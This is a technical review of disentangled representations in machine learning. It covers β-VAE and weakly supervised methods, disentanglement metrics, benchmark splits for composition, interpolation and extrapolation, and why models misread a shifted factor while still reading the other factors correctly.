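# Compositional and extrapolative generalisation in disentangled representations: why other factors can still be read when one leaves its training range

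## What is a disentangled representation, and in what ways can test images differ from training images?

A disentangled representation is a numerical description of an image, or of other data, with a separate part for each property that can be changed independently. Machine-learning researchers call these properties factors of variation. For a drawing of one white shape on a black background, the factors might be the kind of shape, its size and its position. A disentangled representation of the drawing would have one number that changes only with size and another that changes only with position. The lists of numbers that neural networks produce from images are often entangled, with every number depending a little on every property.

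A small drawing program might have three settings: shape (heart, square or ellipse), size, and horizontal position. If y stands for the settings and x for the resulting image, the program is a function g, called the generator, with x = g(y). In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) assume that g is smooth and that two different settings never produce the same image. The generator then has an inverse, g⁻¹, and the learning task is to find a function f from images to settings that is as close to g⁻¹ as possible.

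Training covers only some settings of the factors, so a function can invert g perfectly on every training image and still give arbitrary outputs on other images. In the tests considered here, only the choice of settings changes. The generator stays the same, and so does each factor's mechanism (the way it acts on the image). A model that had recovered g⁻¹ for all settings would therefore read the factors from test images as accurately as from training images.

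One way to obtain f is to train a network directly on images labelled with their factor values. The other is to combine an encoder, which turns the image into a representation z, with a readout, a small model trained on labelled examples to predict the factor values from z. Schott and colleagues freeze the encoder before they train the readout, so training the readout does not change z. A decoder maps a representation to an image and is the learned counterpart of g.

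Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define a representation z as disentangled when each factor corresponds to exactly one coordinate of z, or one group of coordinates, and the groups do not overlap. Changing one factor then changes only its own coordinate or group. A group reserved for one object or concept is called a slot. Some factors need more than one coordinate. For example, angles of 1° and 359° give nearly identical images but lie far apart on a line. Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, point out that a single coordinate with a bell-shaped distribution cannot capture a factor that lies on a circle.

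The field has no agreed formal definition of disentanglement. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, note that the original wording allows several neurons per factor, while most of the scores in use assume one. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018) starts instead from transformations, such as shifting or rotating an object. It requires the representation to transform correspondingly, with each kind of transformation acting on its own part of the representation. A representation is invariant to a change in the image if it stays the same, and equivariant if it changes in a corresponding way. In a disentangled representation, the position coordinate is equivariant to sliding the heart to the right, while the shape and size coordinates are invariant to it.

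### How training can separate the factors

The best-known method without labels is the β-VAE, a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE trains an encoder and a decoder together. For each image the encoder outputs a probability distribution over z, and the decoder tries to rebuild the image from a sample of it. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, trained such a model to maximise

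E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution q(z|x) departs from a fixed prior p(z), a bell curve with independent coordinates. With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A larger β reduces how much information z can hold, and the independent prior encourages the model to store that information in coordinates that vary independently of one another.

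Higgins and colleagues tried this on images of hearts, ovals and squares, with ten coordinates and β = 4. Five coordinates became informative: one each for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and two for rotation, which behaved roughly like a sine and a cosine. The other five carried almost no information. The representation was entangled when β = 0, and too large a β also harmed disentanglement. The narrow channel makes reconstructions blurry, a trade-off that *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) aimed to reduce.

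This success does not come with a guarantee. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot settle what the factors are. A simple case shows why. Suppose size s and position p are independent and, on suitable scales, both follow a standard bell curve. Define two new quantities:

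a = (s + p)/√2 and b = (s − p)/√2.

The coordinates a and b are also independent, and each also follows a standard bell curve. Enlarging the heart changes both of them, but a decoder that converts a and b back into size and position and then draws the heart produces exactly the same images at the same frequencies as the original program. Therefore, no method that uses only images can tell the two descriptions apart.

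The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. There are always infinitely many remappings that preserve the distribution and make every new coordinate depend on every old factor almost everywhere. The factors are therefore not identifiable, meaning that the data and assumptions together do not determine them, even up to harmless ambiguities such as their order. A method can still succeed in practice, since real generators have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit, but its success then depends partly on the assumptions built into the model. The experiments in the same study, which covered more than 12,000 models, six methods and seven datasets, are consistent with this. Random seeds and tuning parameters mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models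 without labels.

Training on pairs of images can avoid the problem the theorem describes. In two neighbouring video frames, a heart may have moved while its size and shape stayed the same. Nobody labels the factors, but training uses the fact that the two images share some of them, which is a form of weak supervision. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out when several kinds of weak supervision, including matched pairs, guarantee disentanglement. Locatello, Poole and colleagues then showed that knowing how many factors changed is enough, even without knowing which ones. Their result requires the factors to be continuous and independent, and the generator to be smoothly invertible. The set of shared factors must also vary enough from pair to pair that, for each factor, two of these sets sometimes have only that factor in common.

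The a-and-b description shows where the extra information comes from. When only the heart's position changes, both a and b change, so changing one factor does not change just one part of the description.

Their practical algorithm, Ada-GVAE, adds one step to the β-VAE. For each pair of images, it measures the distance between the encoder's two distributions on every coordinate. It treats a coordinate as shared if this distance is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest distances, and replaces the two distributions on that coordinate with an average. The two images then have the same distribution on each shared coordinate, so only the remaining coordinates can encode what changed. In theory, this recovers the factors, though possibly in a different order and with each one separately rescaled, perhaps nonlinearly. Schott and colleagues caution that such guarantees hold only for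 the training distribution.

### Scoring the separation

To compare models, researchers need a number. The most common choice in this literature is the disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams, the D in DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness). It requires a dataset with known factor values. One trains a readout to predict each factor from z and records how important each coordinate was for each prediction. For coordinate i, one then divides its importances by their sum, so that they form a distribution P over the K factors, and computes

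D = 1 − H(P),

where H is the entropy of P with logarithms to base K. A coordinate that matters for one factor only scores 1. One that matters equally for all of them scores 0. If there are three factors and a coordinate serves two of them equally, it scores about 0.37. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to the coordinates that matter more, so dead coordinates hardly count.

Completeness applies the same calculation in the other direction to measure whether a single coordinate captures each factor. A rotation coded as a sine and a cosine can therefore have perfect disentanglement but imperfect completeness. Informativeness is the readout's prediction error.

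The disentanglement score depends on the readout. On images of a coloured teapot, Eastwood and Williams measured 0.66 for a β-VAE with a linear readout and 0.90 for the same model with a random forest, so scores from studies with different readouts are not directly comparable. Mahon and colleagues add that scores which check coordinates one at a time, or which rely on a linear readout, miss information that several coordinates hold only jointly. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) later connected the framework to identifiability and added measures for the size of a representation and for how powerful a readout it needs. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) applies this extended version to methods for finding concepts inside trained networks.

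### Three sets of test images

Exact scores require exact factor values, so most of the experiments use artificial or tightly controlled images. Three datasets recur. Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released dSprites, which adds rotation and vertical position to the running example. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018), usually called Shapes3D, contains rendered views of an object in a coloured room. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, which contains photographs of 3D-printed objects on the tip of a robotic arm, along with two simulated versions of the same scenes.

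| Dataset | Factors (number of values) | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), viewing angle (15) | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) | 1,036,800 per version |

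Each dataset contains every combination of factor values exactly once, which makes clean experiments possible. The one flaw is that a square in dSprites looks the same after a quarter turn, so the image does not uniquely determine its rotation and the generator is not strictly invertible.

It also makes the factors statistically independent, which they seldom are in real collections of images. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021) give foot length and body height as an example of correlated factors. They proved that when the true factors are correlated and the model's prior treats its coordinates as independent, only an entangled representation can reach the best possible fit to the data. Training a β-VAE on such data can therefore favour mixing the factors.

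### Kinds of shift

Test images can differ from training images because the generator has changed, as when there is blur or snow on the lens, or when training uses simulated images and testing uses photographs. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* found that learned representations transferred poorly from simulation to photographs. This report considers shifts that keep the generator the same but change which factor values occur.

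The ways test images can differ from training images are easiest to picture on a grid. For images of hearts, the grid might have three sizes (small, medium, large) down the side and three positions (left, centre, right) along the top. Each of the nine cells is a kind of image, and an experimenter chooses which cells to use for training.

| Split | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random selection from the whole dataset | the rest |
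| Composition | every cell except large hearts on the right | large hearts on the right |
| Interpolation | small and large hearts, at every position | medium hearts |
| Extrapolation | small and medium hearts, at every position | large hearts |

The random split is the baseline. With many factors, it also leaves most exact combinations out of training, but the training set has similar images on all sides of each missing one. In a composition split, training includes every value of each factor but omits a whole region of combinations. Interpolation and extrapolation test new values of a factor, which lie between the training values in interpolation and beyond them in extrapolation. Both need a factor with a natural order, so experimenters do not apply them to shape. When only one factor takes unseen values, it is called the shifted factor, and the experimenter can measure separately how well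 a model reads it and how well it reads the others. Schott and colleagues made this comparison for 17 learning approaches.

Tests of composition vary in difficulty. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) divided each of the five dSprites factors into three bins. Their easy version withheld one of the 243 resulting combinations, namely ellipses in one range of sizes and one range of rotations in one corner of the image. A harder version withheld every square in the right half of the image, whatever its size, rotation or vertical position, which removed a sixth of the dataset. A model can pass the easy test by treating the missing images like very similar training images, but the harder test leaves fewer of these.

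The splits also differ in whether size and position stay independent in the training data. In the extrapolation row of the table, the training cells form a rectangle, and size and position are still independent within it. The composition split removes a corner, so a large heart never appears on the right and size gives some information about position. Träuble and colleagues argue that this kind of dependence makes the two factors harder to separate.

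### The hope of free recombination

Montero and colleagues trace the idea that people build new wholes from familiar parts to a 1988 article by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. For example, someone who has seen only blue squares and red circles can still recognise a red square. Bengio, Courville and Vincent gave the standard early statement of this hope for learned representations in *Representation Learning* (2012), where they wrote that what a learner finds out about one factor mostly "generalizes in many configurations of the other factors". Mahon and colleagues credit the concept of disentanglement to Yoshua Bengio's work from 2009.

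Disentangled representations are attractive partly because they could reduce the number of training images a model needs. dSprites has 737,280 combinations of factor values but only 113 individual values. A model that learned each value once and combined them freely would need a tiny fraction of the images, and that fraction would shrink with every factor added.

In an early test, Higgins and colleagues removed some combinations of factor values from training, including all small squares, which left about 55 per cent of the images. They then gave the trained encoder pairs of withheld images that differed in one factor, and used a linear classifier to identify that factor from the change in the representation. The β = 4 model did well and the entangled β = 0 model did significantly worse. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because identifying which factor changed is easier than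 reading its value.

Recombination is also limited, by definition, to familiar values. A heart larger than any in training has no familiar size to combine with its familiar position, and Montero and colleagues warn that compositional representations may be inadequate for extrapolation. Separating the factors gives a reason to expect a correct reading of the heart's position, but not of its size.

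Higgins and colleagues had already found something similar with shape. They took an encoder trained on hearts, ovals and squares and applied it to mushrooms, rectangles and triangles, using a linear map to connect it to a decoder trained on the new shapes. The reconstructions had roughly the right position, size and rotation, but sometimes the wrong shape. The linear map was fitted on half of the new images, so the test was not entirely on unseen data, but the encoder had not been trained on any of them.

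## What happens to the other factors when one factor leaves its training range?

Higgins and colleagues found that an encoder could estimate a mushroom's position and size without having trained on mushrooms. Schott and colleagues looked for this behaviour on a much larger scale. They trained more than 2,000 models from 17 learning approaches on part of a dataset, tested them on the rest, and scored how well they predicted each factor separately. Every approach did much worse when the test images contained factor values, or combinations of values, that were absent from training. But when only one factor took unseen values, the models mostly misjudged that factor and could still predict the others. We call this pattern partial modularity.

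### How the benchmark divides the images

The 17 approaches range from the label-free β-VAE and the weakly supervised Ada-GVAE to networks that learn directly from labelled images. Some of these networks had first learned to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. The architectures vary from fully connected networks to deep convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the image.

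The four datasets are dSprites, Shapes3D, the photographs from MPI3D, and CelebGlow, the researchers' own set of faces made with a generative network. CelebGlow's factors include hair colour and smile. All the models performed worse on unseen values and combinations as the images became more realistic.

The splits are easiest to follow on dSprites.

| Factor | Number of values | Values withheld for extrapolation | Values in the narrow band for composition |
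|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 3 | 0 | no band |
| Size | 6 | 2 | no band |
| Rotation | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| Horizontal position | 32 | 7 | 3 |
| Vertical position | 32 | 7 | 3 |

In the extrapolation split, a training image may not contain any withheld value. The share of dSprites that remains for training is

4/6 × 32/40 × 25/32 × 25/32 = 32.6 per cent.

The column headings in the paper's table of training and test shares are swapped, so this third of the images appears to be the test set. The paper's text gives roughly 30 per cent for training, which agrees with the calculation.

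The remaining 67.4 per cent of the images, those with at least one unseen value, form the test set. From the same fractions, about 63 per cent of the test images have exactly one unseen value and 37 per cent have two or more. A model's overall extrapolation score therefore mixes images with one factor outside the training range and images with several factors outside it.

The composition split uses the narrow bands in the last column. An image goes into training if its rotation, its horizontal position or its vertical position falls in the band for that factor. The test images are those with all three factors outside their bands. Training therefore gets

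1 − 36/40 × 29/32 × 29/32 = 26.1 per cent

of the dataset, and every training image has at least one factor in a narrow band of values. In about nine out of ten of them it is exactly one. A heart at an ordinary horizontal and vertical position, for example, appears in training at only four of the 40 rotations. Any two of the three factors take ordinary values together somewhere in the training set, but all three never do.

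This is a severe test. On dSprites, it withholds almost three quarters of the images, while the harder of Montero and colleagues' two tests withheld a sixth. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, place it among the splits that leave out only a corner of the space of combinations. They call it shallow because a test image can share all but one of its factor values with some training image, which is true but doesn't take into account how many images are withheld. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) has since used the composition split in experiments on Shapes3D and MPI3D.

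### What the scores mean

For each factor i, the score is

R²ᵢ = 1 − MSEᵢ / σᵢ²,

where MSEᵢ is the mean squared error on the test images and σᵢ² is the variance of the factor over the whole dataset. Perfect prediction gives 1, which the published tables show as 100. A model that gave the factor's average value for every image in the dataset would score 0. There is no lower limit.

ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, is a typical case. On the MPI3D photographs it scored 100 on the random split, so the network can extract the information it needs from these images. It scored 26.3 on composition, 29.4 on interpolation and 22.0 on extrapolation. A ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of millions of photographs in about 21,000 categories, reached 54.1 on extrapolation, still little more than half the score on familiar values. This is also a less clear test of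 extrapolation, because the ImageNet photographs may have included objects in many of the places and sizes missing from the MPI3D training images.

A score of 22 can understate what the network has learned about the unseen images, as a worked example shows. Suppose a factor is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and training covers values up to 0.78, roughly the share of positions that dSprites training keeps. The variance over the whole range is 1/12, or about 0.083.

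A model might fail by clamping, which means predicting the nearest training value, here 0.78, for anything beyond it. The error then runs from 0 at the edge of the training range to 0.22 at the far end. Its mean square is 0.22²/3, or about 0.016, so R² on the unseen part is 1 − 0.016/0.083, or about 0.81. A model might instead predict the training mean, 0.39. The unseen values average 0.89, which is 0.5 away, and the mean squared error is about 0.254.

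| Prediction for every unseen value | R² on the unseen part |
|---|---|
| The true value | 1 |
| 0.78, the nearest training value | 0.81 |
| 0.5, the mean of the whole range | −0.87 |
| 0.39, the mean of the training values | −2.05 |

So a model can score 0.81 without having learned anything about how the factor continues beyond 0.78. Always guessing the middle of the whole range would score 0 on the full dataset, but it scores well below 0 here because all the test values lie at one end.

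The clamping score also depends on how finely the factor is divided. Clamping scores 0.77 with the 32 discrete positions of dSprites instead of a continuous scale. With six evenly spaced sizes and the two largest withheld, it scores 0.14, because one step in size is a fifth of the range. For a factor with three levels, such as camera height in MPI3D, clamping at the second level when the true level is the third scores −0.5. Predicting either neighbour of a withheld middle level also scores −0.5, so interpolation may be no easier than extrapolation for such coarse factors. This may partly explain why ResNet-50's scores on the two splits are so close.

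These differences matter because the headline scores are averages over a dataset's factors. On dSprites, a model that clamped every unseen value and read every familiar value perfectly would average about 0.87 over the extrapolation test set. On MPI3D, which has seven factors, an average of 0.22 could come from five perfect readings and two at −1.73, or from seven mediocre readings. The average alone therefore gives no information about modularity. Assessing modularity requires scoring each factor separately on images where only one factor has left its training range.

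### Moving one factor at a time

Schott and colleagues tested this using only the test images in which exactly one factor takes a value absent from training. In the dSprites extrapolation split, these make up a little under two thirds of the test images. The test applies only to interpolation and extrapolation, since in a composition split every factor value appears in training.

The scores for the shifted factor dropped sharply. The scores for the unshifted factors mostly stayed near those on the random split, but they varied more, and in some cases they fell. In the running example, a model that has never seen a large heart will probably get its size wrong and its position right.

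Schott and colleagues say in their abstract that the models are "quite modular" provided that only a single factor is out of distribution. The test does not cover images with two or more unseen values, and it does not go very far out of range. The sizes in dSprites run from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so with the two largest withheld, the biggest test heart is only 25 per cent wider than the biggest training heart. An encoder that reads this heart's other factors correctly might not do so for a heart three times the size.

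Camera height in MPI3D is the main exception. When Schott and colleagues shifted it outside the training range, the readings of other factors also got worse, probably because raising the camera moves everything else in the picture. The object on the robotic arm appears in a different place and from a different angle, even though neither joint of the arm has moved. A network has to take camera height into account to work out the joint positions from the image, and it hasn't learned to do that for unfamiliar heights. In dSprites, by contrast, enlarging a heart leaves its centre where it was. Whether modularity survives seems likely to depend a good deal on whether the shifted factor changes how the others appear in the image.

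### How the models miss

Schott and colleagues also examined what the models predicted for the shifted factor. In extrapolation they used a ratio of distances,

r = |prediction − m| / |true value − m|,

where m is the mean of the training values. If r is 0, the model has predicted the mean. If r is 1, the prediction is as far from the mean as the true value is. The ratios were generally below 1, and the researchers concluded that models tend to predict values from the range they have already seen.

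The ratio supports that conclusion only loosely, because several kinds of error give the same number. Take the earlier example, with training up to 0.78 and m = 0.39, and suppose the true value is 0.9. A clamping model predicts 0.78, and

r = (0.78 − 0.39) / (0.9 − 0.39) ≈ 0.76.

A model that regresses to the mean, moving every prediction about a quarter of the way back towards it, also predicts 0.78 here and has r ≈ 0.76. A value of r below 1 therefore does not show whether a model is clamping or regressing to the mean. Because the ratio uses only distances, even a prediction of 0, at the wrong end of the scale, would give r ≈ 0.76.

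Plotting the prediction against the true value would help distinguish clamping from a constant proportional pull. With clamping, the prediction stays at 0.78 as the true value rises, so r falls from 1 at the edge of the training range to 0.64 at the top, whereas a constant proportional pull keeps r the same throughout. The near-perfect scores on the random split already rule out a strong proportional pull over the whole range, because it would also make predictions less accurate for values seen in training, but a pull could still begin outside the training range. R² on the shifted images would also help, because the two extremes are 0.81 for clamping and −2.05 for predicting the training mean.

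Errors were also correlated across models. When one model misjudged the shifted factor in an image, others tended to misjudge it in the same way. This makes it unlikely that the models guess at random once a factor leaves its range, but it does not establish that they have all learned the same faulty rule. If two models both output something close to 0.78 for every unseen position, their errors are both close to 0.78 minus the true position, so the errors correlate almost perfectly however the two networks work internally.

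### Earlier signs and later tests

Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) had earlier found the failure on shifted values, in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, but could not see what happened to the other factors. They trained networks on puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which one chooses the missing panel of a three-by-three grid from eight candidates. A rule might be that the shapes grow darker along each row. In the interpolation version, the networks trained on alternate values of colour and size and were tested on the values in between. In the extrapolation version, they trained on the lower half of the values and were tested on the upper half.

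Barrett and colleagues' best network chose the right panel in 64.4 per cent of the interpolation puzzles, compared with 79.0 per cent of held-out puzzles that used training values. In the extrapolation test, its accuracy fell from 69.3 per cent on training values to 17.2 per cent on values outside the training range, where guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the network's visual processing may have failed on inputs outside its training range, since the puzzles followed the same logic with both sets of values.

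That reading is consistent with partial modularity, but the evidence is indirect. The network gives a single answer per puzzle, so if it gets the colour of the shapes wrong but their number and position right, the answer is still wrong, and the score doesn't show which properties it got right. Another result suggests some entanglement. The same network solved 78.3 per cent of ordinary puzzles when the properties irrelevant to the rule stayed constant, but only 62.6 per cent when they varied at random. A network that kept the properties cleanly separate should be better at ignoring the irrelevant ones, although identifying the relevant property is a separate difficulty.

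Camposampiero and colleagues come closest to replicating the overall results. They did more than 5,000 training runs on six datasets, using only supervised networks, and included newer architectures such as vision transformers. Their results on dSprites and Shapes3D were similar to those of Schott and colleagues, but their networks did considerably better on the MPI3D photographs. They could not determine why, because the two studies differ in the models, the image preparation, and the task, which here was to choose among labels for each factor instead of predicting a number.

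No model in the new study generalised properly to unseen factor values. This agrees with the earlier result, but the new finding is less informative because the task changed. An ordinary classifier has one output for each label, and if a label never occurs in training, the network learns only to avoid it, so failure is almost guaranteed. By contrast, a network that predicts a number can in principle produce 0.9 after training on values up to 0.78. The new study also counts an image as correct only if the network gets every label right, so it cannot confirm or refute the single-factor result.

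The two studies also found different effects of pretraining. In the earlier one, pretraining raised ResNet-50's extrapolation score on MPI3D from 22.0 to 54.1. Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained networks generally did worse than networks trained from scratch. But they tested new combinations of familiar values, and their networks were pretrained on the smaller ImageNet-1k, so both findings may well be correct.

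*Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (Sethi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer counterpart to the single-factor test, in image generation. The study trained diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step, on simple 64 by 64 pixel drawings. The model receives the factor values as input and must draw the matching picture, so it learns to approximate the generator, not the generator's inverse. The study then uses simple image measurements to determine the size, position, rotation, shape and colour of what the model has drawn.

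One requested value was outside its training range, and the others were within theirs. The table gives the percentage of drawings with the correct value.

| Factors the model controls | Shifted factor | Shifted factor correct | Unshifted factors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, size | size | 21.8 | position 100 |
| Position, size | position | 3.7 | size 8.9 |
| Position, rotation | rotation | 0.0 | position 100 |
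| Position, rotation | position | 0.8 | rotation 54.4 |
| Size, position, shape, colour | size | 54.6 | position 100, shape 100, colour 100 |
| Size, position, shape, colour | position | 0.0 | size 79.5, shape 32.0, colour 100 |

When size or rotation leaves its training range, the model shows almost pure partial modularity. For example, it draws a heart of the wrong size in exactly the right place. When position leaves its range, accuracy on other factors falls too, by widely varying amounts. Size accuracy drops to 8.9 per cent in the model with two factors but only to 79.5 per cent in the model with four. The last two rows describe a single trained model, while the others average six training runs, so the difference between them may partly be chance.

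Moving position outside its training range probably damages the other factors partly because the object breaks up. In a model that controlled position alone, Sethi and colleagues observed that requests for a position far outside the training range could produce several circles or otherwise break up the single object. Measurements of size or shape will fail on such a picture, however well the model has processed the request for them. Colour would survive, because fragments of a red heart are still red, and colour did stay at 100 per cent.

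These models did not always clamp. In all three runs trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, the model drew a radius of 24 acceptably but failed from 27 onwards. Even the failed circles were closer to the requested size than the nearest training size was, except at a radius of one pixel. For rotation, ten runs used the same architecture and data, but the results depended heavily on the random seed. The models trained on angles from 45 to 315 degrees. Four runs handled the missing angles with a mean error below two degrees, while three others had errors above 30 degrees near zero, the angle furthest from the training range. The missing angles were an easy test because Sethi and colleagues supplied each angle as a sine and a cosine, which puts 359 degrees next to 1 degree and leaves no missing angle more than 45 degrees from the training range.

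## Why does the shifted factor fail while the others hold?

Suppose a network has trained on small and medium hearts, and is then tested on hearts that get larger with every image but stay in the same place. If its outputs stop changing once the hearts are larger than any in training, the network stays right about position and gets increasingly wrong about size. Partial modularity could therefore arise in a network that has learned nothing about how to extrapolate size. This explanation is an inference from how training works, not an established result, and it depends on whether outputs do level off.

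In symbols, let factor i go a distance δ beyond its training range while factor j keeps a familiar value. Suppose the network reads both correctly at the edge of the range, and that beyond the edge the output for i changes by a per unit of δ and the output for j by b. The errors are then

|1 − a|·δ for factor i, and |b|·δ for factor j.

Levelling off means a = b = 0, which gives an error of δ for i and no error for j.

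Inside the training range, the data push the network towards a = 1 and b = 0. They favour b = 0 because size and position are independent in the extrapolation split, so a position output that changed with size would be wrong on some training images. The data do not fix either slope outside the range. If both slopes are 0 there, the position output keeps its training slope, while the slope of the size output falls from 1 to 0.

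The composition split teaches this constancy less cleanly, because its factors are correlated. On the three-by-three grid of hearts, removing the large hearts on the right gives size and position a correlation of −0.23. The dependence is stronger in the dSprites version that Schott and colleagues used. Among training images whose horizontal position lies in its narrow band, 10 per cent have a rotation in the narrow band for rotation. Among the other training images the share is

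0.1 / (1 − 36/40 × 29/32) = 54 per cent.

So horizontal position does carry information about rotation there, and a network can gain from letting one reading influence the other.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, analysed a kernel model, a simplified model that predicts by comparing an input with the training examples. This model allows an exact check of the constancy argument. Each input is a set of components, such as one size and one position, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that the output for any test input is a sum of values attached to those of its components, and combinations of components, that occurred in training. A new size has no such value, so for a heart of any new size the outputs depend only on its position, and the size output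 falls back to a constant.

The position output survives, but it shrinks towards the mean. During training the model stores part of the answer under particular pairs of size and position, and a new size matches none of those pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld worked out the shrinkage for a task of adding two hidden values, and the same calculation applies to reading position at a new size. The model predicts m times the true distance from the mean, with

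m = nS / (1 + (n − 2)S).

Here n is the number of sizes in training, and S measures how strongly the representation encodes single components rather than pairs (S = 1/2 means it doesn't encode pairs at all). With S = 0.4, m is 0.67 after training on one size, 0.89 after four (the number the dSprites extrapolation split retains), and 0.95 after ten. Varying a factor more widely in training therefore helps preserve the readings of the others. The main limitation is that the components have no order, so the largest training size is no more similar to a new, larger size than the smallest is. As a result, the model can fall back to the mean but cannot clamp to the largest training size.

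### Bars on a line of pixels

A toy case with ordered values shows that a very simple model can look modular. The training images are bars of one, two or three lit pixels, at every position on a long line. The test image is a five-pixel bar covering pixels 8 to 12. Suppose the model finds the training images that differ from the test image in the fewest pixels and averages their labels. Three training bars tie, each differing from the test image in two pixels.

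| Bar | Length | Centre | Left edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels 8–10 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Pixels 9–11 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Pixels 10–12 | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Average (the prediction) | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Test bar | 5 | 10 | 8 |

The prediction has the right centre but the wrong length, which is partial modularity with clamping, so its left edge is off by one pixel. The same model therefore counts as modular if we describe the bars by centre and length, but not if we describe them by left edge and length. If we use the left and right edges as the factors, the test does not involve extrapolation, because pixels 8 and 12 both occur as edges in training and only their combination is new.

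Whether a network has to extrapolate also depends on how its input is described. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) considers a network that learns sin(x) from values of x between −π and π. The network has to extrapolate beyond π if its input is the raw number x, but it only has to interpolate if its input is the pair (sin x, cos x), because the training values already cover the circle on which every such pair lies.

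A linear readout of the same bars gives the opposite result, with the shifted factor (length) right and the unshifted one (centre) badly wrong. It adds up one weight per lit pixel. If every weight is 1, it counts the lit pixels, so it gives the correct length for a bar of length 5 without having seen one. It cannot give the centre properly, because a longer bar adds up more weights. Away from the ends of the line, the best linear readout multiplies a bar's distance from the middle by 3L/7, where L is the bar's length. This multiplier is 0.43 for the shortest training bar, 1.29 for the longest and 2.14 for the test bar. The readout was already inaccurate about the centre in training, which a real network would not be, but the example does show that partial modularity depends on what kind of rule the network has learned.

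Some theory suggests that real networks resemble the averaging model. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) starts from a known result about infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. Averaged over random initialisations, such a network's prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend on the network's measure of similarity between images. A network with several outputs applies the same weights to the labels of every factor. If these weights are positive and sum to 1, like the three thirds in the bar example, no prediction can leave the training range. The predicted position is still correct whenever the heavily weighted images lie evenly around the true position. However, the weights can be negative, so the formula does not rule out extrapolation.

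Video generation models come closer to outright matching. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) found that models asked for motion outside their training range imitated the closest training example, judging closeness first by colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. Sethi and colleagues' four-factor model lost accuracy in the same order when position left its range, with colour unharmed and shape losing the most. This agreement rests on a single model and may be a coincidence, but it suggests that matching protects some unshifted factors much better than others. A network that imitates training examples in its output may still hold the relevant information internally. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that whether a scene is physically plausible can be read from the internal states of video models, even when the videos they generate are implausible.

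### Straight lines outside the data

The best-known theoretical result on extrapolation seems at first to contradict levelling off. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that very wide two-layer networks of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, become linear far from the data. Along any ray from the origin of the input space, the slope of the output approaches a constant, and the discrepancy shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In their experiments, networks of various depths and widths became linear almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines fitted the outputs with R² above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

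The networks could extrapolate linear functions, provided the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when Xu and colleagues held one input fixed or allowed some inputs to be only positive or only negative.

If a network continued its slopes of 1 for size and 0 for position in straight lines, it would read both correctly. But a growing heart does not move in a straight line through the space of images. When a bar grows from pixel 10 to pixels 9–11, for example, continuing the change in a straight line would make pixels 9 and 11 twice as bright, whereas the real five-pixel bar lights up pixels 8 and 12. Moving along a ray from the origin only brightens the whole image. Images also fail the condition about covering every direction, because raw pixel values are never negative. The theorem therefore implies little about what a ReLU network will output for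 an oversized heart.

Architecture also matters. Ziomek and colleagues studied layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed mean and spread for each input. They proved that without it, some training sets make the expected output of an infinitely wide network grow without limit, and that a single normalisation step anywhere in the network keeps the output bounded. Consistent with this, their small networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data on one-dimensional curves, while those with it soon levelled off.

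Predictions that level off outside the training range can be more accurate. In one of their tests, networks were trained to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested on larger ones. R² on the larger proteins was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without, although the two kinds of network performed almost equally well within the training range.

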